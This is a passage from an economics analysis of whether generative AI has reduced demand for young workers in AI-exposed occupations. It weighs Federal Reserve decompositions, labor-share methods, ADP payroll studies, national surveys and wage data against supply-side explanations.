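| Positive demand | 19% | 33% | 25% | 16% |
| Negative demand | 17% | 20% | 21% | 23% |
| Positive supply | 30% | 20% | 26% | 14% |
| Negative supply | 35% | 26% | 27% | 46% |

The share of negative supply shocks rose from 35% in 2022 to 46% in 2025, but it was lower in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 share is based on only 56 observations, from seven service industries over eight months, and 26 of them were negative supply shocks. If five of those 26 had been classified differently, the share would have been 37.5%, close to the 2022 share.

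The shares count months and ignore how large the shocks were. When size is counted, demand shocks account for most of the recent slowdown in services employment. Employment there grew 1.29% in the year to August 2025, about half a point less than its long-run average of 1.76%. Past demand shocks account for 0.41 points of the shortfall and supply shocks for almost none, partly because supply shocks offset each other across industries. For example, they took 1.7 points off employment growth in professional and business services and added 0.7 points in trade and utilities. Supply shocks do explain why services pay grew faster than usual. Dvorkin and Marks conclude that supply had become the dominant force in services by 2025. That conclusion fits the frequency of the shocks and the growth of pay better than the slowdown in services employment.

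They attribute the negative supply shocks mainly to immigration policy. Less immigration lowers γ, so employment grows more slowly and pay rises. It also reduces the job growth needed to keep unemployment steady. Brave, Crust and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Making Sense of Labor-Market Indicators Amid Data Imperfections* that US employers now need to add only 25,000 to 100,000 jobs a month to do so. A monthly gain of 60,000 jobs would have looked weak in 2022, but it may now reflect a smaller supply of workers rather than a fall in demand. However, employment barely grew between April and August 2025, which put job growth below even this range.

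Dvorkin and Marks test the labels against events that should have affected some industries more than others. High interest rates should reduce demand most in industries that rely on outside finance. They measure this reliance as the share of investment spending that a typical firm cannot pay for from its own cash flow. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the more dependent industries did have somewhat more negative demand shocks. Industries with more immigrant workers had somewhat more positive supply shocks in 2023 and 2024, when immigration was high, and more negative ones in early 2025, after the government restricted it.

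Dvorkin and Marks say these comparisons are not a formal validation, that "the empirical relationships are weak", and that other explanations are possible. The comparisons suggest that the labels contain some information about credit and immigration. They do not test whether the method would identify a fall in demand from automation, especially one that raised average pay.

Slow-moving pay also complicates a monthly method. If demand falls and employers leave salaries alone, the employment surprise is negative and the wage surprise is close to zero. The sign of the wage surprise then depends on noise in the pay data, so the rule would classify about half of such months as demand shocks and half as supply shocks. Noise cannot fully explain 2025, when negative supply shocks in services were twice as common as negative demand shocks. Something was also raising measured pay above its predicted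 path. It could have been a shortage of workers, a change in who was employed, or inflation, which affects the results because Dvorkin and Marks use wages in current dollars.

### The information industry in August 2025

The information industry, which covers software publishing, film, broadcasting and telecommunications, employs many people whose work AI can do. In August 2025, its employment fell at an annualized rate of 6.2% while its hourly pay rose at 9.7%. Employment was below the VAR's prediction and pay was above it, so the month counts as a negative supply shock.

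A firm that stopped hiring juniors because a model could do their work would produce the same two signs. Demand would fall, but average pay would rise because the remaining staff earn more. This is an interpretation that Dvorkin and Marks do not raise, and nothing in their data shows that juniors were the ones who left. Pay could also rise for people who kept their jobs if AI took over the easy tasks and left the expert ones, as in Autor and Thompson's model.

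Cutting juniors could have produced the right signs but, by a rough calculation, not the whole 10.4-point surprise in pay. Employment fell at an annualized rate of 6.2%, or about 0.5% in the month. If everyone who left had earned half the industry's average pay, the average would have risen by about 0.26%, or 3 points at an annual rate. Even if they had earned almost nothing, it would have risen by only about 6 points. The effect on average pay could have been larger if employers also hired experienced people in place of juniors, because the net fall in employment would then understate how much the staff changed.

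A shortage of workers is also possible, since stricter immigration rules could have reduced the supply of foreign engineers. But Dvorkin and Marks name agriculture, construction, hospitality, food services and healthcare as the industries reporting concerns about shortages, and they offer no separate evidence for the information industry. That industry accounts for only 2.4% of the jobs they study and includes both cable installers and programmers, so a rise in its average pay might have nothing to do with the jobs AI can do.

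Monthly noise probably explains much of the size of these movements. Over the year to August 2025, employment in the industry fell 0.9% and pay rose 6.5%, far less than the annualized figures for the month. Employment growth was 1.7 points below its long-run average, and the method attributes about 1.1 points of this gap to supply shocks and about 0.6 to demand shocks. Even over the year, pay grew twice as fast as usual while employment fell. Economists would have to follow individual workers to find out whether pay rose because of raises or because of a change in who is employed.

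### Two models at the Federal Reserve Board

*Model Perspectives on Supply and Demand Factors behind a Soft Labor Market*, a note for the Federal Reserve Board by Cascaldi-Garcia and Morales-Jiménez (2026), uses two models to examine the slowdown in US hiring during 2025. Both attribute most of the slowdown to supply, with some weakness in demand.

Their VAR has two series for the whole economy, private employment gains and wage growth after inflation, and uses the same sign rules. In early 2025 job growth and real wage growth both slowed, so the estimated contribution of demand shrank and turned negative in the spring. After that, job growth kept slowing but real wage growth did not, so the model assigns the further slowdown to supply. The result depends heavily on how quickly pay reacts, because real wage growth would also have held steady if employers had cut hiring and left salaries alone.

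The two analyses disagree about earlier years. In the Board's note, Cascaldi-Garcia and Morales-Jiménez find that supply drove most job growth from 2022 to 2024, when immigration was high. Dvorkin and Marks find strong demand in goods industries in 2022 and in services through 2023. One likely reason is inflation. In mid-2022, prices were rising by about 7% a year and hourly pay by about 5.5%, so pay was growing unusually fast in dollars but falling in real terms. Fast job growth therefore looks like strong demand if pay is measured in dollars, but like ample supply if pay is adjusted for inflation. Dvorkin and Marks acknowledge that real wages would be more appropriate, but they used dollar wages to get timely results, since inflation figures arrive two to four weeks later. The Board's note also counts the long-run trend in job growth as supply, while Dvorkin and Marks keep it separate.

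The note's second model is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a simulated economy of households and firms fitted to many data series at once. Cascaldi-Garcia and Morales-Jiménez use it to explain why the share of the population with a job fell by 0.4 percentage points between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. They argue that a slump in demand large enough to cause this fall would also have cut working hours, wage growth and economic growth by much more than the data show. In the model, supply shocks therefore account for most of the fall.

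But these are shocks to aggregate supply (how much the economy can produce and at what cost), which is broader than labor supply. Some are changes in labor supply, such as fewer people than expected working or looking for work. Others are unexpectedly high productivity and unexpectedly long working hours, which in the model "lead firms to economize on workers". In the two-curve model, a firm that needs fewer workers at a given wage has a lower α, which is a fall in labor demand.

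If AI allowed firms to produce the same output with fewer people, it would appear in this model as strong productivity and count as a supply shock. The note's finding that supply caused most of the 2025 slowdown is therefore no evidence against automation. The note does not discuss AI, though, and productivity can rise for many other reasons. The finding would be stronger evidence about automation if the note separated the effect of productivity from the effect of people leaving the workforce.

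### More labor-market series

Brave and colleagues use 94 monthly labor-market indicators from 1960 to 2026, including job openings, unemployment and measures of pay. They summarize the common movements in these series with four factors and use sign restrictions to match the factors to labor demand, long-run labor supply (mostly population growth), short-run labor supply (how many people work or look for work) and matching efficiency (how easily job seekers and open jobs find each other). The four factors account for 76.7% of the variation in the data. The sign restrictions still allow a range of answers, but the range is narrow because so many series have to fit at once.

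Brave and colleagues find that labor demand began to decline in mid-2022 and eventually fell by about as much as in a typical recession, only more gradually. Short-run labor supply fell too, so job growth slowed while unemployment rose only moderately. They give demand a larger role than the Board's note does. The note's VAR identifies demand shocks only from employment and real wages, and pay responds late. Brave and colleagues also use openings and hiring, which react sooner. The decline in demand began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI cannot have started it.

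Even 94 indicators do not show why demand weakened, because none of the four factors is specific to automation. The labor demand factor falls whether firms stop hiring because borrowing is expensive or because software does the work.

### Output and labor's share of income

In the two-curve model, a recession and automation both lower α, so pay and employment fall in either case, and those two series alone can't separate the causes. Data on output can, at least after a few years. In a recession, firms need fewer workers because they sell less, but when machines take over tasks, firms can produce as much as before or more.

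Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2020), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, built a method on this difference. They simulated a standard growth model 10,000 times with different parameter values and looked for movements that held in nearly all the simulations. Only automation raised output while lowering both real wages and hours worked. Weaker bargaining power for workers also raised output and lowered wages, but it raised hours. Stronger competition between firms and cheaper or better investment goods both raised output and wages, but moved profits in opposite directions. A recession would not fit the automation pattern, because output falls too.

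They then applied these signs to quarterly US data on output, wages, hours and profits from 1983 to 2018. The results also show how each shock affects labor's share of income, the part of output that goes to workers as pay. In percentage terms,

change in labor share = change in wages + change in hours − change in output

Suppose automation lowers wages 1% and hours 2% and raises output 1%. Labor's share of output then falls by 4%, for example from 60% to 57.6%. If a recession lowers wages 1%, hours 2% and output 3%, labor's share does not change. Bergholt and colleagues find that automation explains at least half of the variation in labor's share, and over 80% in the short run, although it has little effect on total output. Rising profit margins are the second most important cause and matter more after 2009.

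Labor's share is also useful because average pay can rise when juniors leave, even as total pay falls. In the earlier example of a firm that cut 20 of its 50 juniors, average pay rose 8.3% while the total wage bill fell from $9 million to $7.8 million. If output stayed the same, labor's share fell by 13%. The table shows how the third and fourth series would separate cases that look the same in wages and employment alone.

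| Cause | Average pay | Employment | Output | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | down | down | down | unclear |
| Automation that lowers pay | down | down | up | down |
| Automation that removes mostly junior jobs | up | down | up or unchanged | down |
| Fewer people offer to work | up | down | down | unclear |

Bergholt and colleagues' method would misclassify the third case, because higher output with higher average pay fits their pattern for better investment goods. In an extended version with a fifth shock, they attribute higher output and pay with fewer hours to "superstar" firms, large companies that take market share from rivals that employ more people for the same sales. Other causes could also fit their automation pattern. They acknowledge that moving production abroad might raise output and lower both wages and hours.

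*Understanding the Transatlantic Divide in Labor Income Shares*, a follow-up by Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues (2026), separates automation from trade. It divides the share of patents that relate to automation by imports as a share of the economy, and requires automation to raise this ratio and globalization to lower it. Between 2001 and 2014 the underlying US labor share fell by 6.2%, of which automation explains 5.0 points and globalization 0.7. In the main version of the model, which combines the two as labor-saving technology, the US estimate hardly changes when the researchers use other measures of labor's share. The results for Europe are much less stable. The estimated effect of labor-saving technology on Europe's labor share from 1961 to 1980 ranges from −3.8% to −11.3%, depending on how much variation in the long-run trends the researchers allow for in advance.

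These methods work too slowly to detect the effects of generative AI early. In several of the simulations, automation lowers output before raising it, so the original study applies its sign restrictions 16 quarters after a shock. For a shock in the quarter when ChatGPT appeared, that is the last quarter of 2026. The follow-up uses an eight-year horizon, and its data end in 2023. Both studies also cover whole economies, where a large fall in demand for a few kinds of office worker could go unnoticed. Statistical agencies publish output for industries but not for occupations, so nobody can calculate labor's share for programmers or customer service agents. For those jobs, economists have to use employment and pay records detailed enough to separate young workers from experienced ones, and raises from changes in staff.

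## Payroll records: fewer young workers, steady base pay

ADP handles payroll for US firms that employ more than 26 million people, and its monthly files give each worker's age, salary and, in most cases, job title. The August 2026 revision of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues uses records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that appear in the files every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Because the set of firms is fixed, measured employment does not rise or fall when ADP gains or loses a customer.

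They sorted occupations into quintiles by their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. The least exposed quintile includes warehouse laborers, hotel housekeepers and plumbers. The most exposed includes accountants, customer service representatives, software developers and, less intuitively, chief executives. In November 2022, the most exposed quintile accounted for 38% of the jobs and the least exposed for 6%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the series every month.

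### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed quintiles was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. If that growth came from young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs, the gap overstates how many jobs young people have lost. For example, suppose each group would have had 100 workers, but five people join the less exposed group instead of the exposed one. The counts become 95 and 105, a gap of 9.5%, although the exposed group has lost only five jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%.

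Older workers saw no similar decline, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%. Because workers under 26 are less than a tenth of the sample, employment in the most exposed quintile still rose by about 4% across all ages, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

News reports on earlier versions of the study gave the shortfall as 13% and then 16%, which makes 19% look like the next step in a series. Those two figures came from a different method, a regression that compares exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm:

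ln(expected number of young workers) = F(firm, month) + G(firm, quintile) + D(quintile, month)

F captures anything that affects a firm's young workforce equally in all five quintiles, such as a bad year for sales. G captures lasting differences in the firm's mix of jobs. D measures the remaining change in each quintile relative to the least exposed one, so a firm that cuts its young staff by 10% in every quintile adds nothing to D. With data to September 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a relative decline of 15 log points in the most exposed quintile (a log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, or about 1% for small changes). By then, employment in the two most exposed quintiles had fallen by only 6%.

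On the simpler measure, the shortfall widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. But the within-firm estimate for the most exposed quintile shrank when Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the link between ADP's job codes and the exposure scores, filled in missing job titles, and reran the regression with the sample rules of August 2025. The decline in that quintile went from 11.7 log points to 5.3, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In the second most exposed quintile, it went from 10.5 to 12.8 and remained significant. So a good part of the 19% reflects differences between firms. Firms with many exposed young workers grew their young staff more slowly in all kinds of jobs, for reasons that may or may not include AI. AI alone also doesn't easily explain why, within firms, the second most exposed quintile lost more than the most exposed one.

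The missing job titles also affect the size of the decline. ADP has no title for about 30% of the workers, so the researchers fill one in from the same person's earlier records or, if those have none, from later ones. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell 8% without filled-in titles and 12% with titles filled in from both directions. One likely reason is that the last month of data has no later records to use, so the procedure adds more people to 2022 than to 2026 and makes every group appear to grow more slowly. This should affect the comparison between exposed and less exposed jobs less than it affects the 11% fall.

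### Fewer hires

A group of workers shrinks if fewer people join it or more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who wasn't there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it, whether they quit or were laid off. They calculate annual rates by dividing twelve months of hires or separations by the size of the group a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and all levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, while a gap in hiring opened between the two after 2022.

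Fewer young workers left exposed jobs, as happens when other offers are scarce. If young people had been losing interest in these jobs, more should have quit. But this is only modest evidence for a fall in demand, because new hires are the most likely to leave. A firm that hires fewer people, for any reason, will have fewer departures a year later.

An economy-wide hiring slowdown could also produce part of the gap. Most people who take jobs requiring a degree start at 22 or later, and about a quarter of any four-year age group ages out each year. When hiring stops, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs therefore falls quickly. In jobs that people enter at 18, workers already on the payroll turn 22 and replace some of those who age out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by examining jobs in which few workers have degrees and 18- to 21-year-olds, and found a similar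 divergence in both.

### Automating and complementary use

If AI is reducing demand for young workers, their employment should fall most in jobs where people use AI to do the work rather than to help someone do it. Anthropic publishes data on both kinds of use. It counts a conversation as automating when the user hands Claude a whole task or keeps pasting back error messages until the task is done, and as complementary when the user works on a draft with Claude, asks it to explain something or has it check finished work.

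Brynjolfsson and colleagues included automating, complementary and total use in one regression for each age group. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower between November 2022 and June 2026. The gap was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for workers over 50. Complementary use had no clear association with employment growth for the young and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. With more recent usage data, the estimate for the youngest group falls to 8 points.

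This is the study's best evidence that AI has something to do with the decline, since a general slowdown in office hiring would not obviously vary with how people use a chatbot. But the usage data come from one company's customers, and Yin and Ogut's results changed a great deal when they varied the source of usage data. The complementary group also includes occupations such as registered nurses and general maintenance workers, which may be growing for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. Those states may also be the ones where technology firms had hired most heavily.

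The timing makes it unlikely that a fall in supply, caused by students avoiding jobs that AI automates, explains the pattern for most of the period. People who graduated in 2023 or 2024 had usually chosen a major before ChatGPT existed, and changing course that late is expensive, though they could still have applied for other kinds of jobs. The argument weakens from about 2026 on, because new graduates include people who chose their subject after seeing what language models could do.

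### Base pay

ADP also records annual base salary, which the researchers adjust for inflation. Average base pay has moved similarly in more and less exposed jobs at every age. Because averages can mislead when the mix of workers changes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at workers who stayed with the same employer and at new hires.

Pay rose more slowly for people who stayed in jobs more exposed to AI. This was as true of older workers as of young ones, and the differences were small compared with the gap in employment. Starting pay for young hires had no clear relationship with exposure, while starting pay for older hires rose a little faster in exposed jobs. Young software developers are a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, their pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers, though the difference had narrowed by 2026. The researchers suggest that firms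 may have cut back mainly on lower-paid engineers, or that fewer young people were seeking the work.

Base salary leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares, which make up the largest part of pay in some of the most exposed occupations. If a developer with a $120,000 salary and $40,000 in shares and bonuses loses half the extras, total pay falls 12.5% but base pay does not change. Employers can also adjust bonuses and share grants more easily than salaries, so an early fall in pay would probably appear there. The main results also exclude part-time workers, so someone whose employer cuts the job to half time drops out of the data, and the lost pay is not recorded.

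### What falling employment with flat pay implies

When the wage does not change, the formulas that recover the demand and supply shifts become very simple:

Δα = Δγ = Δln E

If relative pay did not change, the elasticities don't affect the calculation. A 19% shortfall is 21 log points, so demand for young workers in exposed jobs and the supply of them must both have fallen by 21 log points relative to other jobs. A single cause could have reduced both, for instance if the same news discouraged employers from hiring and graduates from applying. But supply would also have had to keep matching demand as the gap grew from 15% to 19%, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

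If demand alone had fallen and pay could adjust freely, relative pay should have dropped by 21/δ percent, where δ is the elasticity of labor supply. Fan's estimate for moves among cognitive occupations, 4.8, implies a fall of about 4%. The uniform estimate of 3.12 implies about 7%, and the estimate for moves between different kinds of skill, 1.10, implies 19%. The ADP records show no such gap in base pay for new hires. Young workers move more easily than others, so their δ may be higher than any of these estimates, but it would have to be about 20 for the expected fall to be 1%.

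If pay is sticky, the full 21 log points reflect a fall in demand. But pay has been steady for so long that stickiness is harder to accept as the explanation. At 3% inflation, an employer that froze salaries in November 2022 would have cut real pay by 10% by June 2026. Employers could therefore have let pay in exposed jobs fall behind, but for existing staff they have done so only slightly. Many large firms set pay by grade, with the same scale for a junior analyst and a junior recruiter, which would make it hard to pay less in one occupation than another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention such pay ladders in the November 2025 version as part of a possible explanation.

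Changes in who gets hired could also hide a fall in pay, even in the data on new hires. Suppose a firm used to hire ten graduates a year, two each at $50,000, $55,000, $60,000, $65,000 and $70,000 according to their ability, for an average of $60,000. It now wants eight and turns away the two weakest. At the old salaries, the average would rise to $62,500. If the firm also cuts pay by 4% at every ability level, the average is $60,000 again. Hiring of new graduates has fallen 20% and pay for a given ability has fallen 4%, but average starting pay has not changed.

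Drawing on Autor and Thompson's model, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that pay may be rising in some exposed occupations and falling in others, depending on which tasks AI takes over. Comparing averages by quintile would not show this.

If demand has fallen and pay is sticky, some young people should want AI-exposed jobs at current salaries but be unable to get them. If supply has fallen, the missing young workers should have chosen to do something else. Payroll files cannot separate the two cases because they contain only people who were hired. Household surveys also cover people who were not hired.

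### The same comparison in national surveys

The American Community Survey (ACS) is a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. In its data from 2022 to 2024, the latest year available, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was 2.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed one, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The gap in the ADP sample over the same period was 13.2 points, far outside that range. Limiting the ACS to full-time employees, to match ADP, hardly changes the estimate.

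The two sources show similar results in one sector and sharply different results in another. Each gap in the table is the growth of the most exposed quintile minus that of the least exposed, in percentage points, for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Sector | Share of young jobs, ACS | Share of young jobs, ADP | Gap, ACS | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 22% | 34% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
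| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | 20% | 23% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

ADP overrepresents the office sectors where the gap is largest, but this explains little of its difference from the ACS. Weighting ADP's sector gaps by ADP's sector shares gives an average of 12.6 points, and weighting them by the ACS shares gives 10.9. Most of the difference arises within sectors, mainly in education, health and public administration, where employment in the least exposed jobs fell 12% in the ACS but rose 15% in ADP.

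Part of that may be an artifact of the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 responses after revising its estimates of immigration, and it advises against comparing totals across years. In an unweighted count of respondents, employment in those least exposed jobs rises 5% instead of falling 12%, and the gap across all sectors widens from 2.2 points to 4.7, which is still only about a third of the ADP figure.

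The fixed set of firms is another possible reason. Employment at these firms grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, twice as fast as payrolls nationally, because a firm has to survive to stay in the sample. The sample excludes new firms and nearly all firms with fewer than ten employees. If young programmers are joining start-ups instead of established companies, the ADP sample would show a decline in their employment even if there were none in the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find similar patterns when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that version also includes few very small firms. They warn against applying the size of the decline to the whole economy. The evidence is strongest for office sectors, where a national survey shows a gap of about the same size.

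The monthly Current Population Survey (CPS), which supplies the official unemployment rate, is more up to date than the ACS but too small for this comparison. Each month it includes 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. The ADP sample had at least 250,000 workers of that age across all occupations.

### People who never start

The CPS has an advantage over payroll records because it follows the same people for several months, including people without jobs. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, used it to measure moves into and out of work. To reduce noise, they divided occupations into three groups instead of five and averaged over twelve months. The share of 20- to 24-year-olds who worked in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. They calculate that even if each of these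 missing jobs had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage point.

Young workers in exposed jobs did not become unemployed more often than before. Unemployed people found work less often, but that was true of every age and exposure group. The difference appeared among people entering the labor force, such as new graduates. Atkinson and Yamco measured the rate at which entrants had found a job in each exposure category in their first month, instead of starting out unemployed. For young entrants, the rate for the most exposed jobs has fallen more than three percentage points since its peak in November 2023, while the rate for the least exposed jobs has held steady. Earlier business cycles do not show the same pattern.

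Whether this decline reflects demand or supply depends on what the missing entrants are doing. Everyone who enters the labor force starts either in a job or looking for one. If graduates were choosing less exposed work, the rate of entry into that work should have risen as the rate for exposed work fell. It stayed the same, so a larger share of young entrants must have started out unemployed, which favors a fall in demand. The evidence doesn't cover people who stayed out of the labor force, perhaps for graduate school, and some of them may have done so because they expected to find no work.

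Unemployment among recent graduates, however, has not risen as a simple fall in labor demand would suggest. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used CPS data up to August 2026 on graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate in summer 2026 was not higher than in earlier summers by a statistically significant margin, either on its own or relative to the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. The result held when they included graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively searching, which raises the rate by nearly two points.

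This makes a large and sudden fall in demand for graduates in 2026 unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a gradual fall, because the comparison is with the previous four years, and demand for young workers in exposed jobs may have been falling for most of that time. The figures also combine nursing and computer science graduates, and they count a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop as employed.

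That last possibility appears to be common. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, groups new graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI. For the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The ADP pay data would not show a fall of this kind. If 80 of every 100 graduates in a subject used to become programmers at $70,000 and the rest worked in retail at $35,000, their average pay was $63,000. If only 60 now become programmers, the average is $56,000, or 11% lower, even though neither job pays less.

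Lower earnings also help distinguish a fall in labor demand from a shift in supply. People who avoid a field because they have better options should not earn less. A 13% loss is consistent with graduates being unable to get the jobs they trained for. Some may instead have accepted lower pay now for work they think AI will not reach. If so, their pay should catch up over the following years, and earnings records for the 2023 and 2024 graduates will eventually show whether it does.

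## Wage surveys, posted pay and freelance markets

In the ADP payroll records, employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but paid them about the same. But in two other sources of US data, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found that pay fell in exposed jobs while employment did not detectably change. They studied six office-heavy sectors, including information, finance and professional services, and compared jobs at the 10th percentile of AI exposure with jobs at the 90th. By 2025, median hourly pay had fallen 4.9% in the more exposed jobs relative to the less exposed ones. By the first half of 2026, the relative fall was 8.7% for pay in job advertisements and 10.8% for starting pay.

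### The employer survey

The 4.9% figure comes from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), an annual survey of employers by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Azar and colleagues followed 431 occupations in 37 industries from 2018 to 2025 and took their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in more exposed jobs with the change in less exposed ones. In simplified form, they estimated

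ln(median wage) = C(occupation, industry) + S(industry, year) + b(year) × exposure + r(year) × remote work

C captures lasting pay differences between jobs. S captures anything that changes pay across an industry in a given year, such as the effect of higher interest rates on banks. The remote-work term is the share of an occupation's advertisements that offered remote work before ChatGPT's release. Many jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home, and their pay may have changed after the pandemic for that reason alone. The term b measures how pay changed with exposure among jobs in the same industry and year. A shock that hit an industry's office staff harder than its other workers would still affect b.

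Pay in jobs more and less exposed to AI moved together before 2022. The pay gap was too small to distinguish from zero in 2023, but was 6.7% in 2024 and 4.9% in 2025. Each year's OEWS figures combine three years of survey responses, so they show changes in pay late.

The direction of the change is better established than its size, which depends heavily on how Azar and colleagues weight the data. They give extra weight to jobs whose exposure is unusual for their broad occupation, industry and remote-work share, which reduces the correlation between exposure and those characteristics. The average fall after 2022 is 4.6% with these weights, about 1.3% without them over the same range of exposure, and about 6.8% with weights calculated another way.

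The employment result is much less precise. The best estimate for 2025 is a 4.8% fall in employment in the more exposed jobs, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 16%. These estimates are too imprecise to detect a shortfall the size of the one in the ADP sample, where total employment in the most exposed quintile fell short by about two points.

So the survey does not show that pay fell without job losses. If only demand fell, the two-curve model predicts that employment drops by δ times the fall in pay. With Fan's lowest estimate of δ, 1.10, a 4.9% fall in pay implies a 5.4% fall in employment, close to the best estimate. Even with the highest, 4.8, the predicted fall is 21%, just inside the interval.

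### Starting pay from online profiles

For more recent data, Azar and colleagues used records from Revelio, which builds employment histories from online résumés and professional profiles. They tracked 1.7 million combinations of firm, occupation and metropolitan area. They compared different jobs at the same firm in the same year, so a company-wide pay freeze would not affect the estimate, and removed changes common to each metropolitan area. The gap in starting pay grew from about 4% in 2023 to 10.8% in the first half of 2026.

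They also removed every change that affected an occupation nationally, locally or within a firm. That leaves only differences in specialty within an occupation, for example between two firms whose staff have the same occupation but do somewhat different work. Exposure still predicted lower starting pay, and the coefficient almost doubled, from −0.140 to −0.262. A slump in hiring for a whole occupation, such as software development, can't account for this result. But the remaining differences in exposure are small, and measuring them depends on Revelio assigning job titles to the right specialties.

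Some evidence also links the fall to AI use. Where some workers listed generative-AI skills on their profiles, starting pay fell about 7% between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure, against about 3% where nobody did. Workers who listed these skills started on 8% to 9% more than comparable colleagues. Azar and colleagues treat these results as descriptive, because changes in pay may affect who learns the skills and who lists them.

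The main weakness is that Revelio does not observe what each new hire earns. It predicts a starting wage from the firm, job title, location, seniority and tenure, using pay in advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey. Across occupations and industries, its predicted wages have a correlation of 0.81 with those in the OEWS, so they rank jobs well but may not track changes over time.

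Predicted wages also make it hard to test for composition effects. Azar and colleagues controlled for the sex, race, education and experience of new hires, which barely changed the coefficient, from −0.140 to −0.132. But two people with the same title at the same firm get nearly the same predicted wage, however able they are. The test would not detect a firm that started hiring weaker candidates for less money, or one that hired only the strongest and paid them less than before.

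The results by seniority suggest that the mix of jobs changed. By 2026 starting pay had fallen 7.5% for junior positions, 3.2% for mid-level ones and 1.8% for senior ones, though the last figure is not statistically significant. Weighted by their shares of new positions, these falls average about 5%, about half the overall fall of 10.8%. The comparison is rough because the samples differ somewhat, but one explanation is that a growing share of new positions in exposed work was junior, which would make average starting pay fall further than pay at any given level.

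Advertised pay does not depend on Revelio's prediction model, so its 8.7% fall is evidence that the model did not create the whole decline. But not every advertisement lists pay, and California and Washington began requiring employers to publish pay ranges in January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release. If employers had previously listed pay mainly for their better-paid openings in exposed occupations, the new laws would have lowered average advertised pay without any employer paying less. The controls remove changes that affect all jobs in a metropolitan area equally, but not changes that differ by exposure.

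### What job-switching adds

Azar and colleagues found that the share of workers who left their employer in a year fell by 3.0 percentage points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, about 19% of its earlier level. Almost all of this came from moves to a new job within 90 days, which fell by 2.8 points, or 29%. Departures without a new job did not change detectably. If people had been leaving exposed jobs by choice, more of them would have moved to other employers, and firms would have had to raise pay to keep the rest.

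Lower pay and fewer moves are consistent with workers receiving fewer outside offers. The ADP records also show fewer departures, which makes a mass exit from exposed work unlikely but does not rule out a rise in labor supply. If AI allows less expert people to do a job, as in Autor and Thompson's model, existing workers face more competition, get fewer offers and earn less. The interval around the employment estimate is wide enough to allow for these extra workers. The mobility data also leave out students who chose another field and never started exposed work.

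Azar and colleagues also found that workers became less responsive to pay, measured by how much less often people leave firms that pay more. Firms may raise pay because people are leaving, so the researchers used only the part of a firm's pay that reflects how well it pays in general, estimated from a separate group of occupations. In the most exposed fifth of the data, 1% higher pay reduced departures by about 5.2% before ChatGPT and 2.9% afterwards. In the least exposed fifth, the reduction went from 1.9% to 1.4%.

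They interpret this as a sign that employers gained power over pay in exposed jobs, but the standard monopsony formula does not support that as the reason those jobs fell behind. Their calibration sets ε, which measures how readily a firm's workers leave over pay, to twice the response of departures to pay.

| | ε before | ε after | Worker's share of output before | Worker's share after | Implied pay cut |
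|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 3.7 | 2.7 | 79% | 73% | 7% |
| Most exposed fifth | 10.3 | 5.9 | 91% | 85% | 6% |

The implied pay cut is about the same in both groups, so greater employer power would not create a gap between them. Workers may have become less responsive everywhere simply because the job market cooled after 2022. Lower demand for exposed work explains the gap better, although Azar and colleagues say their estimates cannot separate lower demand from more selective hiring or difficulty moving to less exposed jobs.

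### Industries and occupations where average pay rose

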